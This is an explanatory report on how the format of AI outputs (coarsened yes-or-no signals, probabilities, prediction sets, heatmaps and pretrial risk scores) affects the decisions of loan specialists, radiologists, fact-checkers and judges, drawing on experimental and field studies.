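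The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The 50% signal beat the percentage whether it came early or late in the session. But the margin of error around the 4-point advantage runs from less than 1 point to more than 7, and the advantage shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications each person saw. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted advantage was 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

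The pattern across applicants fits the theory better than the average alone could show.

| Model's score | No AI | Percentage | Signal cut at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 80.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34–66 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67–100 | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |

The signal's advantage over the percentage was largest for middling scores, where a specialist who disagrees has little reason to change their mind after seeing a number such as 55%. When the specialist's own estimate was 33% or lower, accuracy was between 58% and 59% in all three conditions, so the signal didn't sway these pessimistic specialists, as in the example, but didn't make them less accurate either.

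The percentages may have been poorly calibrated. No applicant in the lowest band repaid on time, which would be odd for calibrated scores unless nearly all the scores in that band were close to zero. If the percentages were off, the yes-or-no signal may have done better partly because it hid their errors.

### What the specialists wanted

At the end, the specialists chose what help to get on two more cases. Sixty-nine chose the percentage, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff they set themselves, and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for it. Those who chose the percentage were willing to give up 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for a yes-or-no signal, which is odd given their choice.

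These sums are far more than the help was worth. Six extra correct decisions in 100 earn 60 cents, or 0.6 cents per case. The specialists either overestimated the benefit or were also paying to save effort. Their choices often didn't match what had worked best for them. Half of those who had earned most with a binary signal chose the percentage. Many who chose a binary signal wanted a cutoff above 50%, although the 70% signal had produced the lowest accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this is because lenders train their staff to look for clearly good applicants, which would make a "yes" with a high cutoff attractive.

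### Differences between people and personal cut-offs

If coarsening works by correcting automation neglect, it should help neglectful people most. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with a question about a factory where one bicycle in ten is defective. An inspector who is right 75% of the time has flagged a bicycle, and the specialist has to estimate the chance that it is defective. The correct answer is 25%. The inspector is a person in one version and an AI system in the other, so a lower answer for the AI system indicates neglect. The 36 specialists who gave the AI system the most weight relative to the person did slightly worse with the 50% signal than with the percentage, but the difference could be due to chance. The other 113 did 4.4 points better with the 50% signal. Answers to a similar question about correlation neglect didn't predict who would benefit.

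Differences by sex and experience are less dependable. After adjustment for the applications they saw, men gained 4.8 points with the 50% signal instead of the percentage, and women gained 1.4. In the simple averages in the paper's appendix, which leave out some decisions, women gained more than men, 6.0 points compared with 3.7. Compared with no AI, the 50% signal helped less experienced specialists more than experienced ones in the adjusted figures, but less in the simple averages. Aside from the legal problems, a lender that assigned signals by sex or years of service would be relying on very weak evidence.

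Dreyfuss and Hoong instead propose setting a personal cutoff based on each specialist's past decisions. Their statistical model estimates how readily a person approves loans and how much weight they give the AI signal. Because there were fewer than ten usable decisions per person in each condition, the model also uses data from similar specialists. The researchers then simulated how each person would decide 1,000 new applications under each cutoff. The model kept 55% of specialists on the 50% signal, moved 30% to the 70% signal and moved 15% to the 30% signal. It predicted an average gain of 2.5 points over giving everyone the 50% signal.

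That gain has appeared only in simulation so far. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered an experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test it on 200 to 300 loan specialists. The first stage would record each person's decisions under five conditions. In the second, half the specialists would receive personal cutoffs, a quarter the 50% signal, and a quarter whichever policy had done best on average in the first stage. The registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results. A reworded seminar abstract for *Calibrated Coarsening* still says only that personal policies "can further improve outcomes".

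### Coarser information or plain advice

With equal payoffs for both kinds of correct decision, "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" amounts to "approve". The 50% signal therefore contained less detail than the percentage and also came close to recommending a decision. The 30% and 70% signals show that a binary format alone achieves little, but they can't show which difference mattered, because a "yes" at 30% is not a recommendation to approve. A sixth condition that showed "55%: approve" could have separated the two effects. If specialists did as well with that message as with the 50% signal, a designer could keep the percentage and add the advice.

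The background information also differed. In the binary conditions, specialists could look up how the model performed at the cutoff used. In the percentage condition, they could look up the average scores of people who did and didn't repay, which is harder to apply to an applicant scored at 55%.

Equal payoffs also made the cutoff for the yes-or-no signal unusually easy to set. If a default costs a lender *c* and a repaid loan earns *b*, the lender should approve a loan only when the probability of repayment is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, that threshold is 80%. The right cutoff would also change whenever interest rates or recovery costs changed, but the lender could still use the percentage.

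Giving people more actions to choose from doesn't necessarily make the percentage more useful. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), people acting as loan officers rated their willingness to approve a loan from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents otherwise, a 4 had half those stakes, and a 3 earned nothing. Ratings of 2 and 1, which leaned toward denial, reversed the payoffs of 4 and 5. If the chance of repayment is *p*, a 5 earns 10(2*p* − 1) cents on average and a 4 earns half that. To maximize average earnings, a person should therefore choose 5 whenever *p* is above 50% and 1 whenever it is below, so there is only one threshold despite the five possible ratings.

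*Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses how the problem changes when a decision maker can pay for a closer review before deciding. The best advice then shows when a review is worthwhile, and it may group cases from both sides of the approval threshold. For example, applicants at 45% and 55% could get the same message, "look closer", because the same action suits both. American mortgage underwriting systems already use categories of this kind, such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

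Other experiments have favoured finer output. In two online experiments by Marusich and colleagues (2023), people made better decisions when an AI system's predictions came with a calibrated measure of uncertainty than when they saw the predictions alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave online participants AI help with fact-checking and, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, found no benefit from coarsening the full score. Their coarse signal showed the average score within each interval, so participants still saw a number, which is less like an instruction than a yes-or-no signal. That could explain the conflicting results, but so could differences in the task or the participants, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

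### Officers who know more than the model

The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had no information that the model lacked, and their opinions added nothing to its score. Ignoring them would therefore have been the most accurate policy. It would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the best form of assistance. Lenders are liable for discriminatory or unexplained decisions, which is partly why they keep people in charge. But a loan officer may also learn something that the model can't. A "no" would then hide from the officer whether the model's estimate was 48% or 5%, much as the silent frost alarm hid the level of risk from the grower with a thermometer.

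Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied officers who did have such information. A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, had relied on an AI model alone for lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and the model rejected too many applicants for the business to grow. The company therefore hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour.

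For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit from the officers' terms with the profit the model's recommendations would have produced. The officers' decisions earned less on average, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but earned more than the model's in 52% of cases. The model had recommended denying 61% of the loans the officers approved. Officers added more value when their notes recorded information that is hard to store in a database, such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit, especially when they overruled the model's recommendation to deny a loan. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, handled complex applications, or worked at peak hours or just before dinner.

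The officers at this lender therefore had useful private information, but their errors cancelled its average benefit. The comparison may be slightly unfair to them, because it covers only approved loans and gives them no credit for refusing bad ones. It also can't show whether a percentage would have helped them more than a recommendation, because the company didn't vary what they saw.

Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment, described in the university's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, in which loan evaluators worked with an accurate algorithm. Some also saw the main factors behind each recommendation. Those who did didn't overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, typically those where the factors seemed to contradict each other. As a result, they wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.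 Frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. The factors helped evaluators find the few cases where the algorithm was wrong, which neither a bare recommendation nor a more exact percentage would have revealed.

Giving lenders more room to adjust a recommendation has also helped. Costello, Down and Mehta added a slider to a platform that recommends how much credit a business should extend to its customers. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, half the lenders received the slider, and their credit risk fell more than the others' did. The benefit was greatest for private companies without social media accounts, about which an automated system probably had less information.

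If reasons help, a designer still has to decide how many to show. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, studied algorithms that pick out a few facts about each case and leave the judgement to the reader. They tested no human participants, but simulated readers who take the highlighted facts at face value, without considering why the algorithm chose them. In data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the readers' losses by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also beat showing all 43, because some facts mislead more than they inform about a particular home. However, the algorithm observes every feature, apparently including the price, so it could choose facts that lead readers to an answer already in its data. A lender's model can't do this for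 a new loan, because nobody knows yet whether it will be repaid.

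## Radiologists shown a probability for each finding

The loan officers in Zhejiang had information that the model lacked, but their employer never varied what the model showed them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI model's probabilities. These probabilities were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing them didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

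### What the radiologists saw

The 227 radiologists worked either for a hospital group in Vietnam or for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. They judged patients from a pool of 324 past cases at Stanford. The AI model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image to give a probability for each of several possible findings. In some experimental conditions, the radiologists also had the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung suggests pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

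Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the patient's history, with the AI's probabilities, and with both. For each finding, they used a slider from 0 to 100% to give the probability that it was present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

To measure how the AI's number changed a radiologist's judgement, the researchers needed that radiologist to assess the same patient with and without it. In Vietnam, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget earlier readings. Another 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once.

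Most chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every case. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Accuracy in this study means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

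### Accuracy and time

Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI gave the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time, more often than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's would have reached 88%.

With the X-ray alone, the radiologists' probabilities were off by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points. The AI's probabilities increased it by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance, and added about 6 seconds, or 4%, to the time spent on each patient. The average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so the radiologists did not ignore the AI.

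The AI's lead depends on who sets the standard. It beat only 43% of the radiologists when the standard was the average opinion of the other participants instead of the specialists. But the AI's help did not reduce the average error by more than about 3% under any of the alternative standards. The pattern of results also stayed the same when the researchers replaced each radiologist's number with the midpoint of one of six verbal categories, such as "unlikely" or "possible".

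### How much of the AI's number gets through

The 18% is only a rough measure of the AI's influence. A radiologist who already agrees with the AI has no reason to move, and one who knows something the AI doesn't should not move all the way. A better measure compares radiologists with someone who combines the two readings correctly. The calculation is simplest in log odds, because there separate pieces of evidence add up. If *p* is the radiologist's own probability, the correct combination is

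log odds of the finding = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + log *L*.

*L* is the strength of the AI's evidence. It measures how many times as often the AI gives this number to patients with the finding as to patients without it, among patients who look the same to the radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues then gave each term a weight:

radiologist's log odds with AI = *d* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b* × log *L*.

Both weights are 1 for a correct reasoner, and automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*. The researchers estimated *d* at 0.88 and *b* at 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that a correct reasoner would.

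Suppose that 20% of patients have a finding, which is odds of 1 to 4. A doctor who has read only a patient's notes puts the probability at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI, which has seen only the X-ray, gives 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. These are six times the odds for an average patient, so if the notes and the image are independent evidence, *L* is 6. The correct odds are then 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence, the doctor reaches only 15%. The typical radiologist's recommendations in the study suggest that they considered a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies ordering a follow-up when the probability is above 33%. A doctor with that threshold would not order a follow-up for this patient, although the correct probability is high enough to justify one.

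Correlation neglect is a different error, in which the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the doctor and the AI both look at the X-ray, notice the same shadow and nothing else, and each arrive at 50%. The AI's number adds no information, so the doctor should stay at 50%. A doctor who treats it as independent evidence sees that the AI's odds for this patient are four times the average patient's, multiplies their own odds by four and arrives at 80%.

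The same error can move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the doctor estimates 50% and the AI, using all the doctor's evidence and more, estimates 30%, which is therefore the correct answer. Because 30% is above the average of 20%, a doctor who ignores the overlap treats it as further evidence for the finding and raises the estimate to 63%. Automation neglect reduces this error, because a doctor who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 raises the estimate only to 53%. Persuading doctors to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, would make the error worse.

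Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists allowed for the overlap. Using a statistical model that predicted the specialists' verdicts, they calculated one version of *L* that accounted for the overlap and one that ignored it. They checked which version better explained 11,420 judgements that radiologists had made both with and without the AI. The version that ignored the overlap fitted much better, although the instructions had told participants that the AI used only the X-ray.

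The evidence for automation neglect is less secure. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the specialists found the condition, and then estimated the weights, they got nearly equal values of 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologists' own. Much of the apparent neglect may therefore reflect how radiologists use the probability scale. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in both the radiologists' data and its own belief-updating experiment.

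People may also give an AI too little relative weight because they overrate their own judgment. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, participants responded to the AI's probabilities about as much as they should have, but relied too heavily on their own evidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

### When the number helped and when it hurt

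The AI's probability helped radiologists most when it was close to zero. Seeing a probability below 20% made them significantly more accurate, but seeing one between roughly 20% and 60% made them less accurate. Accuracy improved slightly between 60% and 80%, though this could be due to chance, and too few cases were above 80% to judge. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

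Correlation neglect explains the harm from AI probabilities in the middle of the scale. Only about 15% of the specialists' verdicts were positive, so an AI output of 40% looks like evidence for the finding, even when it should lower the probability given by a radiologist who has already seen the same shadow. On average, radiologists raised their probabilities when the AI gave 20% to 60%, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them. Automation neglect can't produce this harm by itself. A person who underweights good evidence still adjusts in the right direction, though too little, so any resulting change in their decision is an improvement.

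Agarwal and colleagues tested the explanation by sorting cases according to what a reader who ignored the overlap would do with the AI's number.

| Expected response of a reader who ignores the overlap | Share of judgements | Change in radiologists' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, without going too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, but may go too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
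| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The average effect was close to zero because the gains in a quarter of the judgements almost exactly offset the losses in the rest.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically how such losses depend on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With little overlap, the AI helps even people who ignore the overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse, while a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone. In the model, if the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best in every case.

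### Sending each case to the AI or the doctor

If radiologists have trouble combining the AI's reading with their own, a hospital could give each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate which cases should go to the AI, to an unaided radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's number. Their calculation covers cloudy patches in the lungs and values a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should involve a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's number. Compared with sending every case to radiologists, the most accurate split reduces the cost of errors and saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

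The full probability is still useful under this arrangement because software uses it to route the case, though the doctor may never read it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

The study did not test this policy on new patients, and the calculation treats one finding at a time. Even if the AI can rule out cloudy patches on an X-ray, a radiologist may still need to check it for a fracture, in which case the hospital saves no time. Even so, Eric Topol, a cardiologist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray study, have argued for a "division of labor" between AI and radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

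### Withholding the number

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a general method for deciding when to show people an AI's probability and tested it on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 members of the public judged whether statements were true, with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o beside each one. The researchers plotted how often people were right at each probability shown. They call this curve a "sufficient statistic" because, under their assumptions, it is all a designer needs to know about human behaviour to predict how well any display policy will work.

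The shape of the curve shows whether showing less precise probabilities helps. Suppose a designer replaces 20% and 60% with their average, 40%. If the curve is straight between those points, people will be right equally often either way. If it dips below the straight line joining them, people do better with the separate numbers, and if it rises above the line, they do better with the average. The measured curve dipped slightly, so showing the exact number was best, but it was close to three straight segments, so showing only three values should have worked almost as well.

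When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added information the AI didn't have. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it. The second stage tested five policies on new participants.

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's number | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact number | 72.3% |
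| People decide everything and see one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the number | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the number | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, withholding its probability from radiologists in the uncertain cases made no detectable difference.

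Withholding uncertain numbers would have improved radiologists' accuracy. The fact-checkers' results may have differed because their evidence overlapped less with the AI's. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and their judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so they had little shared evidence to count twice. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, an assumption that usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. A hospital would therefore have to test the policies directly before relying on such a curve.

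The researchers also estimated that if a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That policy would still send some statements to people.

### A short list of diagnoses

A prediction set is a list of candidate answers that includes the correct one in a chosen share of cases. Conformal prediction is one way to build it. Suppose that in 90% of past cases, the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 8%. If the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%, the list will include the true one for about 90% of new patients, provided they resemble the earlier ones. An easy case produces one diagnosis and a hard case several, so the length of the list shows the uncertainty without percentages.

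In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have the expert write a list first and let the AI edit it. They prove that the shortest lists use two cut-offs, one for diagnoses the expert named and another for those the expert left out. For example, the software might drop a named diagnosis only if the AI gives it less than 2%, and add a new one only if the AI gives it more than 15%. If a doctor lists pneumonia and heart failure, and the AI gives pneumonia 60%, heart failure 1% and cancer 20%, the final list is pneumonia and cancer.

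The software sets the cut-offs using past cases that include both the expert's list and the true diagnosis. One cut-off limits how often the software removes a correct diagnosis, and the other guarantees a minimum rate of recovering correct diagnoses that the expert missed. Both guarantees hold however much the expert and the AI overlap, because the doctor no longer has to combine the two. In tests on images, medical texts and numerical predictions, the joint lists could be more accurate than the expert's or the AI's own list, shorter than either, or both.

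These tests measured the lists, not how doctors used them. Noorani and colleagues cite earlier work by Babbar and colleagues in which advice given as a list did improve people's accuracy. A list is less useful for a single finding, such as a cloudy patch, because it can contain only "present", "absent" or both, which makes it another three-value signal.

### Percentages and marks on the image

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants judged an image, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, then its yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage. When the AI was right, participants were significantly more accurate after seeing both than before (*p* = 0.007). But the percentages were a poor guide to whether the AI was right. It gave 99.3% confidence to one wrong diagnosis and 83.6% to a correct one. Because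 participants saw the heatmap first, we can't tell from this experiment how well the percentage would have worked alone.

Marks on the image produced a larger gain in *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* (2026). Ten readers looked for a bright artery on brain scans, a sign of a clot, with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious regions. Their chance of ranking a scan with the sign above one without it rose from 72% to 81%. Specialists improved from 71% to 83% and trainees from 73% to 80%. These readers may have gained when the chest radiologists didn't because a reader can inspect a highlighted artery and reject it, which isn't possible in the same way with a probability of 40%. But the scans, AI systems and mix of patients also differed, and the researchers had deliberately included many visible clots.

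Clinicians disagree about what an AI system should show them. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered both a heatmap and a confidence level essential, but one with 13 years of experience cared mainly about the heatmap. Such preferences may not show which display helps most, since many of the loan specialists asked for the one that had helped them less.

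In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a 2025 study of diabetic eye disease, six ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis and confidence, and then also with up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious areas. The study reports faster and more accurate screening with AI, but three of the six ophthalmologists were among its authors.

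## Pretrial risk scores reduced to six points and one decision

In the experiments with loan specialists and radiologists, researchers chose how much of a model's output each person saw. In many American courts, local policy determines how much the judge sees. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial and on what conditions. The judge often receives a risk score first, after officials have reduced the defendant's record to a few categories.

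The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial risk score. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a court hearing, be arrested again before trial, or be arrested again for violence. The PSA is a points formula that a clerk can work out by hand, not a modern AI model. But courts have used such scores on so many people that researchers have good measurements of how they affect real decisions.

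### One defendant, step by step

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22 and under arrest for shoplifting. He has a pending charge for another theft and one misdemeanour conviction, for which he paid a fine. Last year he missed a hearing because he was in hospital.

The PSA first reduces Daniel's file to nine facts about his age, current charge and record. It leaves out the hospital stay, his job and the value of what he stole. It records missed hearings in the past two years as none, one, or two or more, so missing nine counts the same as missing two.

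The second step turns these facts into points using the weights in the official scoring sheet, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Daniel's record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Open charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed hearing | 2 | 1 | – |
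| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The totals don't show where the points came from. A 45-year-old with an open charge, a misdemeanour conviction, a felony conviction and a past prison sentence also gets 7 points on the new-arrest score, though the two men have little in common.

The third step, shown in the table's last row, merges some of the totals. A total of three or four points for missing court becomes a score of 4, and a total of seven or eight for a new arrest becomes a score of 5. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at four points or more.

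Next, officials look up the scores in a table that each local court system draws up. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) describes the table in Multnomah County, Oregon, which combines the scores for missing court and for a new arrest into five levels of supervision, from none to a weekly phone call with a possible monthly visit. If Daniel is placed at Level 3, the recommendation is a weekly call. The level doesn't show which of the two risks put him there, even though a reminder before each hearing might help him get to court but do nothing to prevent a new arrest.

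The judge makes the final decision. Judges in Multnomah County use the level only to set the intensity of supervision, not to choose between release and jail. In other places the table includes a recommendation to release or detain, so a defendant whose scores lead to a phone call in one county can be jailed in another.

The nine facts can occur in 1,368 combinations, assuming that anyone with a violent conviction or a past jail sentence also has a prior conviction on record. The final scores and flag allow at most 72 combinations, Multnomah's table has five levels, and the decision has two outcomes, release or detention. That is a drop from 10.4 bits to 6.2, then 2.3, then 1.

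### Why the designers chose few categories

Some of the coarsening makes the tool easier to use and to check. The points system is fixed and public, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research emphasises, so a defence lawyer can redo Daniel's sum and find any mistake. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which looks for a better formula for Dane County, Wisconsin, also aims to keep the rule transparent and easy to interpret.

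Rounding may also help a formula work in new places. The developers first estimated how much each fact raised the odds of each outcome. One of them, Lowenkamp, told Stanford Law School (2019) that they rounded these estimates to make scoring easier and the tool more general. Exact weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to estimate them, so they fit less well in another county.

The developers merged neighbouring totals when they found no discernible difference in how people with those totals behaved. They had about 750,000 cases for this comparison, but a county has far fewer. For example, Lovins and Magnuson followed 7,077 people in Multnomah County whose cases opened and closed between June 2023 and December 2025.

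| Score | Missed a hearing | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 30.1% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 32.4% |

People who scored 5 missed court as often as people who scored 6, so six categories were too many for predicting missed hearings. The top group had 339 people, which gives its rate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The county would need roughly 4,700 people in each of two groups to distinguish a gap of 2 percentage points from chance.

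The scores also separate people less well than the AI models in the earlier experiments. Given one person who missed court and one who didn't, the PSA ranks them correctly about 63% of the time. For new arrests, the figure is about 66%. On their own tasks, the lender's model scored 79% and the chest X-ray model 85%.

The same score can also correspond to different percentages in different places. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked the PSA on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. There, 10% of people with the lowest score missed court, compared with 51.5% of those with the highest, a wider range than in Oregon. Printing Oregon's 43% beside a score of 6 would have misled judges in New Mexico, but in both states people with higher scores missed court more often. Both evaluations recommended keeping the tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's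 *How the PSA Works* still describes the same nine factors and six-point scales. Severson and colleagues added that judges should learn more about how uncertain the predictions are, especially for violence.

### What a cut-off costs

If police had arrested Daniel a day later, on his 23rd birthday, he would not have received the two points for youth. His total for a new arrest would have been 5 instead of 7 and his score 4 instead of 5, though he would have been no less likely to steal. A total of 9 gets the same score as a total of 13 but a different score from a total of 8.

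The violence flag shows how much a cut-off can miss when it is badly placed or based on weak information. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged people had a new arrest for violence, compared with 5.8% of the rest. But the PSA flagged only 485 people, so by these figures it identified about one in nine of those later arrested for violence. Violence may be too rare for the formula to predict, or the yes-or-no format may discard what little information the points contain. The county had already decided to withhold the flag from judges, and Lovins and Magnuson supported that decision.

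Cut-offs also affect whether defendants are released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that uses its own risk tool rather than the PSA. The tool calculates a total from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest but shows judges only a score from 1 to 6. A score of 6 brings a recommendation to detain, whatever the defendant's other score. Where the recommendation switches from release to detention, the share of defendants who are released drops by nearly 14 percentage points.

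Sentencing shows a similar jump. An early version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, presented by Doleac (2019), compared people convicted of felonies on either side of a "low-risk" cut-off. Those just above it were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail.

As in the frost example, mistakes near a threshold do little harm on average across the thousands of cases a court system handles. But that average doesn't help a defendant who stays in jail because of one point, and it doesn't account for the legal reasons to treat similar people alike.

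### What judges did with the recommendations

Dane County tested the PSA in a trial that randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw its scores and recommendation. The recommendation came from the county's table and was either a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

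| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it, a larger difference than chance would explain. The judge imposed cash bail about equally often in both groups of cases (25.2% and 25.6%), so the PSA mostly changed which defendants had to pay it.

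To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to compare how often judges made two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But its rate equals the share of all defendants who would behave on a signature bond, minus the share who got one and did behave. The first share is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, with and without the PSA, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

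They found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed hearings, new arrests or violent arrests. Following the PSA in every case would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have missed court or been arrested. Part of the reason is probably the cutoff for cash bail in the county's table. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, but only 18% of defendants missed court. If about 18% would have missed court had they all been released on signature bonds, even a perfect ranking of defendants would have been wrong about half of those it selected for cash bail.

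Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would miss court or face a new arrest if the court instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people were in jail, so their behaviour was unknown. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the researchers could use those judges' cases to estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

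The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct among released defendants than the algorithm would have produced, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half, so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

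The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the algorithm or the judge does better, but they compared different tools with different judges and used different standards. In the Dane County study, a harsh cut-off counts against the algorithm, whereas the mid-Atlantic study measures only how well the algorithm and the judges rank defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing decisions in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

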